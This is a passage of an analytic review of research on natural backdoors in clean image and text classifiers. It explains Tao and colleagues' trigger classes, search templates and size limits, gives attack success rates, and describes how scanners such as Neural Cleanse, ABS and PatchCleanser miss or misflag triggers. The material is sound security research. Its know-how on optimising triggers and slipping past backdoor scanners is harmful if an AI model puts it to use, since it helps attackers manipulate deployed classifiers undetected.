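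They then combine two aims in one quantity to minimise:

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f(g_\theta(\mathbf{x})),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,k\left(\frac{\Phi\big(h(g_\theta(\mathbf{x})),\,h(\mathbf{x})\big)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right]$$

The first term is the loss from the exploitability condition, and the second is the size penalty, weighted by λ. In each round, the search computes both terms for a batch of sample images and adjusts θ to reduce the total.

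The preprint gives the template and the measure of size for each class:

| Class | Template | Size used in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| I | Mask and pattern | ‖**m**(**x**)‖₀ |
| II | Encoder and decoder | ‖g(**x**) − **x**‖₂ |
| III | Mask and pattern | ‖**m**(**x**)‖∞ |
| IV | Encoder and decoder | ‖h(g(**x**)) − h(**x**)‖₂ |

For Classes I and III, Tao and colleagues measure the mask instead of comparing the two pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel can change by more than the mask's value at that point, so the mask gives an upper limit on the change. The real change may be smaller. For example, a white patch on a snowy hillside counts in full, although it alters the picture very little.

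The L0 norm is hard to minimize because it is a count. Slightly reducing a mask value doesn't change the count unless the value reaches zero, so small changes don't show which way the search should move. Earlier scanners therefore used smooth substitutes. As Tao and colleagues explain, Neural Cleanse adds up the mask values, while a later method approximates the count with two curves for each pixel, one for increases in its value and one for decreases.

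The penalty is low for triggers well below β in size, so the search gains little by shrinking a small trigger further. In an example of dynamic triggers from Tao and colleagues, the natural trigger covered 6% of the image, the same as the planted one. This shows that a trigger of that size works, but not that a smaller one would fail.

### Testing the search on planted triggers

Before searching clean models, Tao and colleagues tried their method on models with known injected backdoors. Most of the triggers it found resembled the planted ones. For some attacks, including composite and invisible ones, the triggers looked rather different but still had very high success rates, up to 100%. They explain that the planted composite trigger consists of the general features of aeroplanes, so the search needn't reproduce a particular picture of one.

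The close matches show that the templates can express those planted triggers. The other results are harder to interpret. If clean models contain natural backdoors, poisoned models probably do too, and a search could find one of those instead of the planted trigger. A success rate of 100% would then show only that the search found a working trigger, which might not be the planted one.

### Templates for text

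Text needs three templates. To replace characters or words, Tao and colleagues use the mask formula with values of only 0 and 1. For paraphrases, they use an encoder and a decoder with an extra input q, which specifies a sentence pattern or a style:

$$g(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{Decoder}\big(\mathrm{Encoder}(\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{q})\big)$$

The remaining template, **x** ⊕ **δ**, inserts characters, words or a whole sentence. It has no counterpart for images, because a sentence can grow longer while an image classifier usually takes a fixed number of pixels.

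A search also can't change a word by a small amount, the way it can change a pixel. So existing methods treat each trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjust the weights gradually, and push them towards a single word.

### When a trigger counts as valid

A natural trigger is valid only if it is no larger than its planted counterpart, so the planted triggers that Tao and colleagues illustrate indicate the approximate size limits. The four Class I examples cover 2.8%, 6%, 6% and 50% of the picture. The Class II examples have L2 sizes of 6.22 and 15.39, and the Class III examples have L∞ sizes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The Class IV examples have feature distances of 1 and 1.93.

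The limits vary a lot even within a class. Three of the Class I example triggers cover less than a tenth of the picture, but the composite trigger covers half of it. The size of a planted trigger can also vary between studies. The preprint gives the strength of the original SIG attack as 20/255, or about 0.08, but the weakest Class III example has a size of 0.2. If the illustrated sizes were also the limits in the search, a natural stripe pattern could be more than twice as strong as the original SIG trigger and still count as a natural backdoor.

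Planted triggers can also be far smaller than any of these examples. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences on image models, that a planted one-pixel trigger often achieved an ASR of over 95%. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.002% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. If that attack had set the limit, the VGG16 patch would have been hundreds of times too large. The rule shows only that a natural trigger is no larger than a particular planted one, and choosing a different planted trigger for comparison could give a very different count of valid triggers.

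Tao and colleagues found a patch trigger on an ImageNet model heavily trained to resist adversarial examples, but classed it as invalid because it was much larger than the size limit. They publish no minimum ASR for images, and their results for universal triggers in clean CIFAR-10 models include ASRs from 19% to 100%, so a trigger can meet the size limit but succeed too rarely to be a useful backdoor.

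### The perturbation space

The perturbation space is where the trigger makes its change. It can differ from both the input space and the regulation space. For a simple patch, all three are the same, because the attacker changes pixels and measures the change by counting them. For DFST, Tao and colleagues place the change in the latent space of a generative network, the network's internal description of a picture, and measure the size of the change using the features of a separate, ready-made encoder.

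The invisible attack also works in a latent space. A generative network encodes a string, such as the number of the target class, and hides it in the picture. But the pixels differ only slightly from those of the original, so Tao and colleagues put the attack in Class II. By contrast, the search for filter triggers can apply the convolutional layer directly to the pixels, but it measures the change in features.

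Sorting by perturbation space would group the invisible attack with DFST, although the invisible attack barely changes how the picture looks and DFST visibly changes its light. The regulation space better indicates what the change looks like, but the perturbation space matters more for the search because it determines which template to use. Tao and colleagues called the templates "localized" and "pervasive" in the preprint, and in 2024 described them as pixel-space and feature-space changes. Neither pair of names matches the four classes. The blend attack covers the whole picture but uses the "localized" template, and Class II limits the change in pixel space but uses the feature-space template.

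The template also limits what the search can find. WaNet stretches different parts of a picture in different directions, but a convolutional layer treats every position alike, so the second template can only approximate a warp. If a search for WaNet triggers fails, the model may be resistant to them, or the template may be unable to produce the right warp.

### Text attacks that fit awkwardly

BadNL and LWS replace words with synonyms, and Tao and colleagues classify them in two ways. The table that defines the text categories places both in the syntactic row. The table of example sentences lists their perturbation space as syntactic but their regulation space as "Token/Word". Since the regulation space is supposed to define the category, the second table implies that they belong with the other word triggers. Their size, which is the number of words replaced, also fits that category. One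 example changes "is" to "ranks" and "fabric" to "linen", so its size is 2.

Moving BadNL and LWS to the token/word category would leave only the two kinds of paraphrase in the syntactic category. There would still be three text categories, but readers might mistakenly think that Tao and colleagues' results cover synonyms. Their experiments searched text models only for token/word triggers, and did so by inserting words.

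Insertion also fits the definition poorly. The L0 norm compares two inputs position by position, but adding a word near the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one, so the two sentences would differ at almost every position and in length. Tao and colleagues count the inserted words, which is really an edit distance, the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into the other. Edit distance is still a metric, so the only mistake is calling it an L0 norm.

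TrojanLM resembles the invisible attack in that its change passes through a latent space, because a language model writes a sentence around the trigger words. However, Tao and colleagues measure the change in words. In their example, the trigger words are "window" and "turn", and the whole inserted sentence has nine words.

### Why some cells are empty

If the scheme is arranged as a grid of spaces and metrics, some cells are empty. None of the image attacks limits the L0 or L∞ norm of the features. Tao and colleagues suggest that the L0 cell is empty because it is hard to construct a trigger that changes only a few features and leaves the rest exactly as they were. A pixel usually contributes to many features, so a change to the picture tends to shift most of them a little.

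That reason doesn't apply to L∞. A search could limit the largest change in any feature by replacing the L2 norm in the Class IV penalty with L∞. The cell is empty because none of the 11 attacks works this way, so it isn't evidence for or against such backdoors in clean models. Tao and colleagues expected natural backdoors to exist outside the known categories, and their frequency-space trigger is an example that uses a new space and a new metric.

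All the L2 and L∞ cells for text are empty, possibly because these norms add little to L0 when words are compared directly. Two words are either the same or different, so the change at each position is 0 or 1. If n words change, the L0 norm is n, the L2 norm is the square root of n, and the L∞ norm is 1. L2 therefore ranks changes in the same order as L0, and L∞ is the same whether one word changes or 50. Both norms would be more informative if applied to the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, but Tao and colleagues list no attack that limits changes to those numbers.

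Paraphrases don't fit any of the three norms, because they rewrite the whole sentence. Tao and colleagues suggest measuring grammatical errors or perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the sentence well. Both measure how well written a sentence is rather than whether it keeps its meaning, so a hostile review can score as well as a glowing one. A small distance is therefore particularly weak evidence that a reader would give a paraphrase the same label as the original.

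### Other ways of sorting backdoors

*UNICORN* (2023), a method for recovering planted triggers of different kinds, sorts attacks by where they make their changes. It uses one formula for all of them:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-\mathbf{m})\odot\phi(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{t}\big)$$

The function φ converts the picture into another space, the mask **m** and pattern **t** make the change there, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. Without φ, this is the ordinary formula for a patch. The frequency-space trigger of Tao and colleagues has this form, with φ as a Fourier transform.

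*UNICORN* groups attacks into four spaces: pixel, signal, feature and numerical. It places WaNet in feature space, while Tao and colleagues, who measure its size in pixels, place it in Class II. The two schemes are compatible because *UNICORN* classifies attacks by the space in which they change the picture, and Tao and colleagues by how the change is measured. The numerical space includes BppAttack, which reduces the precision of the pixel values. BppAttack isn't among the 20 attacks in the table above, but it would probably fit Class III because rounding changes each value by only a limited amount.

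Sorting triggers by space helps someone who suspects a planted trigger decide where to look for it. It is less useful for deciding whether a trigger is small enough to count, because a limit that suits a small patch can be quite wrong for a faint pattern across the whole picture, even though both change pixels directly.

Pang and colleagues compare eight planted attacks by whether the attacker can change the network's structure, whether the attack optimises the trigger, whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning (further training by a later user), and whether the attack adapts to defences. One attack adds a module that detects the trigger and overrides the network's answer. Another trains the network so that clean and triggered pictures have similar internal features, which makes the triggered ones harder to detect.

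Their formula for applying a trigger is nevertheless close to the mask template:

$$\mathbf{x}\oplus r=(1-\mathbf{m})\odot\big[(1-\alpha)\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,p(\mathbf{x})\big]+\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{x}$$

Here the mask **m** is 1 where the original pixel stays, the reverse of Tao and colleagues' convention. The pattern is p(**x**), and α is how strongly it shows. Multiplying out the formula gives the mask template with α(1 − **m**) as the mask. The formula produces a Class I patch when α is 1 and only a few pixels change, and a Class III blend when α is small and every pixel changes. Pang and colleagues didn't need to separate the two because they weren't sorting attacks by size.

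The schemes therefore group the same attacks differently. BadNets uses a patch chosen in advance, while TrojanNN fixes the patch's shape and position but optimises its pattern. Tao and colleagues class both as patch attacks and put the reflection attack in Class III. Pang and colleagues separate BadNets from TrojanNN, and group TrojanNN with the reflection attack because both optimise the trigger in some way.

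The scheme in *TrojanZoo* suits someone comparing threats from a dishonest supplier. For instance, a company that plans to fine-tune a downloaded model needs to know whether a planted backdoor would survive. Most of the scheme's distinctions are of little use for natural backdoors, because an attacker who only has a finished, clean model can't redesign the network or train a backdoor to withstand fine-tuning. The attacker can still optimise the trigger, perhaps with a particular defence in mind, and the two-axis scheme is more useful for that because it specifies which forms of trigger to try and how large each may be.

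## Image models: triggers confined to part of the picture

Class I covers patch, dynamic, input-aware and composite triggers, which can change only a limited number of pixels, but by any amount. The table shows what Tao and colleagues found when they searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each type of trigger.

| Trigger | Universal ASR: average | Universal ASR: lowest and highest model | Label-specific ASR: average | Label-specific ASR: lowest and highest model |
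|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89% (Inception v3), 95.54% (VGG11) | 94.52% | 89.90% (ShuffleNetV2 x1.0), 98.70% (VGG11) |
| Dynamic | 83.58% | 59.10% (ShuffleNetV2 x2.0), 97.96% (VGG11) | 89.22% | 53.20% (DenseNet-169), 99.80% (VGG11) |
| Input-aware | 57.73% | 37.46% (Inception v3), 82.08% (VGG13) | 46.99% | 28.40% (RepVGG-A2), 73.80% (GoogLeNet) |
| Composite | 99.95% | 99.86% (VGG16 and VGG19), 100% (three models) | 99.96% | 99.82% (VGG19), 100% (eight models) |

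These figures are averages of the highest attack success rate (ASR) found on each model. The team tried five or six randomly chosen target classes per model for universal triggers, and three to five random pairs of victim and target class for label-specific triggers. The label-specific figures come from the 2022 preprint by Tao and colleagues.

The best result matters to an attacker who doesn't mind which class the model outputs, but it overstates how well a trigger works for a typical target. For dynamic triggers on the CIFAR-10 models, the preprint gives a median ASR of about 70% for most backdoors, well below the averages in the table.

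A trigger that did nothing would still have a universal ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test pictures already belong to the target class. For a label-specific trigger, the baseline is the share of victim-class pictures that the model already mistakes for the target, usually a few per cent at most in an accurate model. The lowest ASR in the table, 28.40%, is well above both figures. But a trigger with that ASR fails on about seven pictures in ten, so it doesn't meet the definition of a backdoor, which requires the trigger to work on most inputs.

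### Patches

A patch is the simplest trigger to search for because the search adjusts a single mask and pattern and applies them unchanged to every picture. Apart from the composite trigger, the planted Class I examples cover at most 6% of the picture. That is a square of about 8 by 8 pixels on a CIFAR-10 picture, or about 55 by 55 on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224.

The pixels needn't form a square, or even touch each other, because the L0 norm only counts them. This matters for defences that expect a compact patch. PatchCleanser, for example, slides black masks over a picture to try to cover the trigger, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. In tests by Tao and colleagues, it could guarantee the right prediction for only 0.20% of pictures carrying a natural patch and for none carrying a natural dynamic trigger. They point out that a trigger spread over a large area requires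 a large mask, which may also hide the object the model is supposed to recognize.

Universal patches worked best on the six VGG models, an older family of networks built from a plain stack of layers, where all had ASRs above 91%. The two MobileNetV2 models, from a family designed to run on phones, had ASRs of about 78%, and Inception v3 had the lowest, at 75.89%. Inception v3 is not particularly resistant to patches in general, since a patch aimed at a single victim class worked on 93.20% of that class's pictures, but finding one patch that worked on every class was harder.

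On ImageNet, almost all the universal patches, including the VGG16 patch, had ASRs above 80%. That is more striking than a similar figure on CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet model has 999 possible wrong classes. Label-specific patches generally had lower ASRs on ImageNet.

Tao and colleagues suggest that a universal trigger exploits features a model has learned for one class, and that different models tend to learn similar features. They suggest that a label-specific trigger exploits whatever distinguishes the victim class from the target class, and that some models may have learned robust features for the class pairs tested.

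That is unlikely to be the full explanation. A universal trigger is also a label-specific trigger for each victim class, and when the classes are equally common, its ASR is the average of its success rates on the individual classes. Suppose a patch makes a model classify 85% of all ImageNet pictures as one target class. If the search for label-specific patches with the same target always found the best patch for each victim class, their average ASR across all victim classes would be at least about 85%. A lower result must partly reflect which class pairs the team happened to sample, or searches that missed the best patch.

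The preprint describes label-specific patches as generally less successful on CIFAR-10 too, yet the best of the three to five pairs had a higher ASR than the best universal patch on 19 of the 20 models. The exception was ResNet-18, where the universal patch was ahead by about one percentage point. These results suggest that some pairs are much easier to exploit than others, and three to five of the 90 possible pairs is a small sample.

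### Scanners that flagged clean models

In 2017, Brown and colleagues showed that an adversarial sticker could fool a clean model. Work on detecting planted backdoors produced further evidence in 2019.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) presents a method for finding and repairing backdoors in neural networks. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which describes a rival scanner, explains that for each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that sends all inputs to that class. The method flags the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. It assumes that an ordinary class needs a large patch to outweigh the real contents of a picture, while a planted trigger can be small.

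Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a VGG19 model for CIFAR-10 in which a yellow rectangle was the planted trigger for "aeroplane". Depending on the random starting point, it had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding a pattern that looked like a wing. No trigger had been planted for "deer", but a search for one produced a patch that appeared to include an antler. Although the model had been poisoned, it had learned the wing and the antler from ordinary pictures.

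Neural Cleanse was worse at detecting larger planted triggers. With a VGG19 model and CIFAR-10, it detected all triggers covering up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones. One possible reason is that the patches it found for the untampered classes were about this size, so a larger planted trigger did not stand out. If so, the failures are indirect evidence of natural patches in the untampered classes.

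Neural Cleanse can also flag a clean model if one class has an unusually small natural patch. But because it compares classes with each other, it would pass a model in which every class had an equally small patch, even though that model would have more natural backdoors.

ABS tests individual neurons, the small computing units inside a network, instead of relying on this comparison. It changes a neuron's output and checks whether this greatly raises the score of a particular class whatever the picture shows. Liu and colleagues recognized that a neuron in a clean model can do this if it responds to a strong, distinctive feature. ABS therefore searches for a trigger that exploits the neuron, and calls the model trojaned if the trigger consistently changes the answer to that class. A natural patch can also pass this test.

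Liu and colleagues used ABS to scan 30 downloaded models that may have been tampered with, and found suspicious behaviour in at least one. The obvious worry at the time was that someone had planted a backdoor, but ABS would have flagged a natural backdoor too.

By 2022, researchers were treating these alarms as a problem in their own right. According to Tao and colleagues, Ex-ray found that natural backdoors caused scanners to report many clean models as poisoned. MOTH made similar observations and proposed retraining models to remove the natural triggers. Both studies mainly dealt with simple patches. When Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and ABS on the models they had downloaded, the only natural backdoors these scanners found were also simple patches.

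### Triggers that move

A dynamic trigger has a pattern and position that depend on the picture. The attacker plants it by applying it to some of the training pictures, and the model learns to give the target class wherever one of the patterns appears. The poisoned pictures have no single recurring patch for someone to find.

The search for a natural counterpart trains two small generator networks, one for the trigger's position and one for its pattern, and leaves the classifier unchanged. The trained generators can then produce a trigger for a new picture without further search.

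Tao and colleagues found such a trigger in DenseNet-161, a clean ImageNet model from PyTorch's website. The victim class was a cat and the target class was a bird. The trigger covered 6% of the picture, and its position and colours changed from one cat picture to the next. The model classified all the altered cat pictures as the bird.

The 100% success rate was probably measured on few pictures. ImageNet divides cats and birds into many classes, so the example presumably concerns one kind of each, and the validation set has only 50 pictures per class. Even 50 successes out of 50 would be consistent with the trigger failing on up to about 6% of new pictures. The example shows that a natural trigger can work while changing its appearance and position, but Tao and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such triggers are.

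Dynamic triggers were less successful than patches across the ImageNet models, but Tao and colleagues describe the dynamic triggers' attack success rates as reasonable in most cases, for both universal and label-specific triggers.

The CIFAR-10 results varied much more for dynamic triggers than for patches, and a model's ranking often depended on the type of attack. ShuffleNetV2 x2.0 had the lowest universal ASR, 59.10%, but its label-specific ASR was 85.60%. The smaller ShuffleNetV2 x1.0 showed the opposite pattern, with a universal ASR of 92.34% and a label-specific ASR of 66.60%. The lower figure for each model is therefore not enough to show that it resists dynamic triggers in general.

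### Triggers that also change shape

The planted input-aware attack also uses two generators, but its masks can have different shapes. The attacker first trains one generator to produce a different mask for each picture, with a limit on the number of pixels. The attacker then trains the other generator, which sets the colours, together with the model being poisoned. Tao and colleagues show a planted trigger that is a red horizontal line, beside a natural trigger that also contains a horizontal line.

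A planted attack has an important advantage here because the classifier learns to respond to the generator's patterns while the generator learns which patterns work. In the search for a natural trigger, the classifier can't change, so the generators have to exploit weaknesses it already has.

Input-aware triggers had lower ASRs than patches and dynamic triggers on all 20 CIFAR-10 models, in both the universal and the label-specific tests. In the universal test, every VGG model had a higher ASR than every other model. The lowest ASR for a VGG model was 66.64%, and the highest for any other model was 66.36%, for GoogLeNet. Tao and colleagues suggest that the variation may come from weaknesses in particular architectures.

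The division disappears in the label-specific results, where GoogLeNet had the highest ASR and VGG19 had only 32.20%. Even the two VGG11 models in the sample had different universal ASRs, 77.46% and 66.64%, so a gap of 11 points between two architectures could be due to differences in training or luck in the search.

Input-aware triggers are the only Class I type with a lower average ASR for label-specific attacks than for universal ones. Part of the gap may arise because the universal ASR is calculated on the whole test set, which includes the target class's own pictures. If the model still assigns all of these to the target, they add 10 points to the universal ASR without any misclassification. Excluding them would lower the average from 57.73% to about 53%. The remaining gap of about six points could come from the particular pairs tested.

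### Why movement makes the attack harder

In principle, a dynamic trigger should be at least as good as a patch of the same size. Generators that give the same mask and pattern for every picture produce an ordinary patch, so the dynamic search could also find the best patch. Choosing a different position for each picture could even help, for instance by covering the most recognizable part of the object.

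Tao and colleagues' explanation is that placing the pattern at random, as the dynamic search does, is harder than always putting it in the same place. A patch fixed in the middle of the picture can hide part of the object as well as add features of the target class. A randomly placed pattern may land in a corner and hide none of the object, and it also has to work against many different backgrounds.

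However, they also say that a generator computes the position from the picture. If the search can train that generator to choose favourable positions, the random-placement explanation doesn't apply, and the lower ASRs would suggest that good dynamic triggers are harder to find rather than rarer. For dynamic and input-aware triggers, the search has to train whole networks instead of a single mask and pattern, which helps explain why the team used far more sample pictures for them than for patches.

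The order also holds only on average. The best universal dynamic trigger beat the best universal patch on seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, including ShuffleNetV2 x1.0, where it led by 12 points. A patch is a special case of a dynamic trigger. If a model has a high ASR for patches and a low one for dynamic triggers, the low ASR doesn't show that the model resists dynamic triggers, because the search may have missed a good one.

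The evidence that input-aware triggers are harder to exploit is more consistent. Tao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the trigger's shape and position both depending on the picture. If the search for natural triggers trains the mask generator beforehand, as the planted attack does, the masks would be chosen for variety. Another difficulty would then be finding colours that work within shapes the search didn't select. A long thin line, for example, has little room for a wing or an antler.

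Size may matter too, because the planted examples of these three types don't all cover the same share of the picture. A fairer test of movement and shape would use the same number of pixels in all three searches.

### Composite triggers

A composite trigger always covers half of the picture, so on CIFAR-10 the search can use 512 pixels, about eight times as many as for a trigger covering 6%. The search also doesn't need to shrink the trigger or choose its position.

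The trigger also removes half of the original picture. If the picture shows a dog, for example, the model has to classify what remains of the dog alongside a half that the search has filled with whatever most strongly suggests the target class. The lowest universal ASR, 99.86%, corresponds to 14 failures among the 10,000 test pictures.

Such uniform success makes the test almost useless for comparing models. The most and least vulnerable CIFAR-10 models differed by about 20 points on patches and about 45 on input-aware triggers, but by only 0.14 on universal composite triggers. Any classifier that uses evidence from the whole picture is likely to change its answer when half of that evidence is replaced. People might also change their answer if they could recognize the added half.

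Another difference is that in the planted attack, neither of the two combined pictures suggests the target class, which is what makes the attack suspicious. The search for natural triggers has no such restriction, so it can fill its half of the picture with features of the target class. A closer counterpart would require the added half to look like a particular class other than the target. If adding half a car to pictures of aeroplanes reliably made a clean model classify them as cats, that would be much better evidence of a flaw.

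As a control, researchers could also replace half of each test picture with the matching half of an ordinary photograph from the target class, and count how often the model predicts that class. If ordinary photographs worked almost as well as the optimised pattern, the high ASR would mostly reflect normal recognition. If they worked much less well, the pattern would be influencing the model more than a real example does.

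Composite triggers raise the Class I averages. Across all four types, the average ASR is about 82% for universal triggers and 83% for label-specific ones. Without composite triggers, both averages fall to 77%.

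## Image models: triggers spread over the whole picture

Triggers in Classes II, III and IV can change every pixel, so each class limits something other than the number of changed pixels. Class II limits the overall size of the change (the L2 norm), Class III limits the largest change to any one pixel (the L∞ norm), and Class IV limits how far the change moves the picture's learned features. Tao and colleagues searched the same 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for seven types of trigger in these classes.

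| Class | Trigger | Universal ASR: average | Universal ASR: lowest and highest model | Label-specific ASR: average | Label-specific ASR: lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | WaNet | 31.50% | 18.90% (ResNet-18), 46.38% (MobileNetV2 x1.4) | 44.50% | 30.80% (ResNet-50), 60.76% (MobileNetV2 x1.4) |
| II | Invisible | 95.53% | 73.45% (ResNet-50), 99.60% (MobileNetV2 x1.4) | 91.22% | 81.80% (ResNet-18), 99.00% (RepVGG-A2) |
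| III | Blend | 86.39% | 61.34% (ResNet-18), 99.91% (RepVGG-A2) | 94.67% | 81.00% (ResNet-50), 100% (ResNet-20) |
| III | Reflection | 79.72% | 60.47% (DenseNet-169), 91.89% (RepVGG-A2) | 83.92% | 71.73% (ResNet-18), 92.04% (VGG13) |
| III | SIG | 68.65% | 39.32% (DenseNet-169), 86.31% (RepVGG-A2) | 73.45% | 58.89% (ResNet-50), 87.22% (VGG16) |
| IV | Filter | 67.99% | 29.51% (VGG11), 94.41% (the other VGG11) | 81.2% | 67.20% (RepVGG-A2), 93.90% (DenseNet-169) |
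| IV | DFST | 89.78% | 74.12% (VGG11), 98.08% (the other VGG11) | 96.64% | 82.30% (VGG13), 99.80% (ResNet-34) |

As with Class I, the averages use the best trigger found on each model, and the label-specific figures come from the 2022 preprint by Tao and colleagues. The table corrects one figure from the preprint, which prints 68.31% as the label-specific average for filters. The 20 values in that column average 81.2%, and only one is below 68.31%, so the printed figure must be a mistake. With the printed figure, filters would appear to work about equally well against one class and against all classes, but the actual gap is 13 points.

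### Invisible noise

In the planted invisible attack, the attacker hides a string in each picture as faint noise and trains the classifier to respond to that noise. A clean model has had no such training, so the natural counterpart shares only the kind of change, which is any change to the whole picture that is small in L2 norm and that the encoder, convolutional layer and decoder can produce.

These triggers had the highest universal ASR of the seven types, above 93% on every model except ResNet-50. Tao and colleagues find this reasonable because they change the entire picture and can better exploit a model's weaknesses. That can't be the full explanation, because WaNet also changes the entire picture and did far worse.

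For the same L2 size, noise is easier to see on a smaller picture. The smaller of the two planted Class II examples has an L2 size of 6.22. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, a change of that size alters each value by about 0.016, or four of the 255 steps from darkest to brightest. On a CIFAR-10 picture, it alters each value by about 0.11, or 29 steps, which would be easy to see. A limit taken from large pictures would need to be lowered to keep a CIFAR-10 trigger invisible.

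### Warping

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) moves parts of the picture by tiny distances. The attacker lays a four-by-four grid of points over the picture and gives each point a random horizontal and vertical shift. The attacker then scales the shifts to an average of about half a pixel and interpolates between the points to get a smooth shift for every pixel. Every poisoned picture gets the same shifts.

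People find warped pictures hard to spot. In an inspection test by Nguyen and Tran, people mistook 38.6% of warped pictures for clean ones, compared with 8.7% of pictures with a patch and less than 3% of blended, reflected or striped pictures.

On clean models, WaNet triggers had the lowest average ASRs of all 11 types, and Tao and colleagues conclude that there are no natural backdoors of this type. The figures do show that WaNet's warps usually fail. The universal average is 31.50%, and it falls to about 24% when the target class's own pictures are left out, assuming the models still classify those pictures correctly.

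But "none" is too strong for the label-specific results. In five of the 20 models, the best warp worked on more than half of the victim class's pictures. The label-specific average of 44.50% is also close to the 46.99% for input-aware triggers, which Tao and colleagues don't describe as absent. If a backdoor only has to work on most of the victim class's pictures, a few of these models have a weak one.

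### Why warps did badly

Tao and colleagues say the ASRs are low because WaNet depends on very specific twists in lines, which don't happen in the real world. If so, ordinary training photographs would contain no examples from which a model could learn to associate such twists with a class.

The original attack provides some support for this. Nguyen and Tran used elastic warps, which bend different parts of the picture differently. They avoided simple changes such as rotating or stretching the whole picture, because moving the camera can produce the same effects. They also found that models poisoned in the usual way achieved high attack accuracy, but by responding to small pixel-level traces left by the warping rather than to the warp itself.

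Nguyen and Tran added a "noise mode" to training so that the models would learn the warp itself. About 20% of the training pictures received a randomly disturbed version of the warp and kept their correct labels. The CIFAR-10 model then gave the target class for 99.55% of pictures with the exact warp and correctly classified 93.55% of those with disturbed warps. If a model needs this extra training to learn a planted warp, it seems unlikely to learn one by accident.

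However, a pattern can be absent from the real world and still work as a trigger. Photographs don't normally contain the faint optimised noise of the invisible type either, yet that noise had an average universal ASR of 95.53%. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain why bending fails as a trigger.

The search may have been unable to produce the right warps because its convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. The layer can shift a whole picture half a pixel to the right by averaging each pixel with its neighbour, but it can't easily shift the left side up and the right side down, as a WaNet warp can.

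Some evidence counts against this possibility. In the tests on planted triggers, Tao and colleagues gave composite and invisible triggers as examples of poor visual matches, but not WaNet. This suggests that the template can produce something a WaNet-poisoned model responds to. But if the model was responding to pixel-level traces, the search could have succeeded by copying those traces without bending the image.

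A search that adjusts the shifts directly would avoid the problem, and Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) built one in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*. Their method gives every pixel a horizontal and a vertical shift and applies the same shifts to all pictures. It computes the new pixel values by interpolation so that the search can calculate which way to adjust each shift. They showed that a single warp can mislead normally trained models on many pictures.

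The method's highest success rates were 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 99.24% on ImageNet. It can warp an image, add noise or do both, so these rates don't show how well warping works alone. Zhang and colleagues also counted any wrong answer as a success, which is easier to achieve than the one chosen class a natural backdoor has to produce.

Making a model predict a particular other class may be especially hard for a warp, which can only move what is already in the picture. Bending a cat's ears could make the cat difficult to recognize, but it won't add the wing or antler that would suggest another class. The search also has fewer numbers to adjust in a warp than in a patch. WaNet's grid has 16 points with two shifts each, or 32 numbers, while an 8-by-8 colour patch has 192. Natural WaNet triggers may therefore be rare even if the explanation about the real world is wrong.

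The L2 limit is another problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that such norms measure warping poorly, so they instead limit how much the shift can differ between neighbouring pixels, to about a tenth of a pixel in their experiments. A good test for natural WaNet backdoors would use a limit like this, adjust the 32 shifts directly, and aim for a chosen class. So far, one rather unsuitable search has seldom found a strong warp, which doesn't show that none exist.

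### Blends, reflections and stripes

The planted Class III attacks add a faint pattern to the picture: a cartoon or random noise for blend, a second picture for reflection, and stripes for SIG. Nguyen and Tran note that SIG and reflection attackers leave the training labels unchanged. The attackers add the trigger only to pictures that belong to the target class, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. The same association could arise without an attacker if photographs of one class happened to contain stripes more often than photographs of other classes.

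All three searches by Tao and colleagues limit the largest mask value, but reflection masks must also imitate glass and SIG masks must form stripes, so those two searches have less freedom to place the pattern. This could explain the order of the averages. A blend trigger can put features of the target class anywhere in the picture, while a SIG trigger can't change anything where the stripes fade to zero. The planted Class III examples have sizes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and blend uses at most 0.2, so the two larger sizes presumably belong to reflection and SIG. If those sizes were also the search limits, blend triggers had the highest ASR despite having the tightest limit.

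The models in the blend average fall into two groups. ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and both VGG11 models had universal ASRs between 61% and 70%, while the other 14 all had ASRs above 89%. The same six models also had the lowest label-specific ASRs, so the split is unlikely to be due to chance in one set of searches.

RepVGG-A2 had the highest universal ASR for all three trigger types. The three ResNets and DenseNet-169 had the four lowest for SIG, at 39% to 51%, while every other model had at least 65%. Universal patches still worked on 86% to 95% of pictures with those four models. Models that partly resist one Class III trigger tend to resist the others while remaining vulnerable to patches, which supports treating Class III as a category.

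### Filters and styles

The planted filter attack uses Instagram filters such as Gotham, which turns a picture greyish, while DFST adds a style such as the light of a sunrise. The search for natural filters applies a convolutional layer directly to the pixels, and the search for natural DFST triggers applies one to learned features. Both searches limit how much the features can change.

DFST triggers did better than filters by 22 points in the universal test and 15 in the label-specific one. This may be partly because the DFST search has more numbers to adjust. A layer that combines 3-by-3 neighbourhoods of three colour channels into three new channels has 81 weights, while the same kind of layer with 64 feature channels has 36,864. Even with far fewer weights, filters often produced a chosen wrong answer by applying the same simple change of colour and contrast to every picture.

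Tao and colleagues suggest that filter triggers vary in success because they exploit weaknesses specific to certain architectures. The results for the two VGG11 models contradict this. One had the highest universal ASR for filters, 94.41%, and the other had the lowest, 29.51%. They also had the highest and lowest ASRs for DFST, at 98.08% and 74.12%. The model with the lowest filter ASR had the highest universal ASR for patches of all 20 models, so it wasn't generally robust. Differences in training, or in how well the search went, seem more likely causes than architecture.

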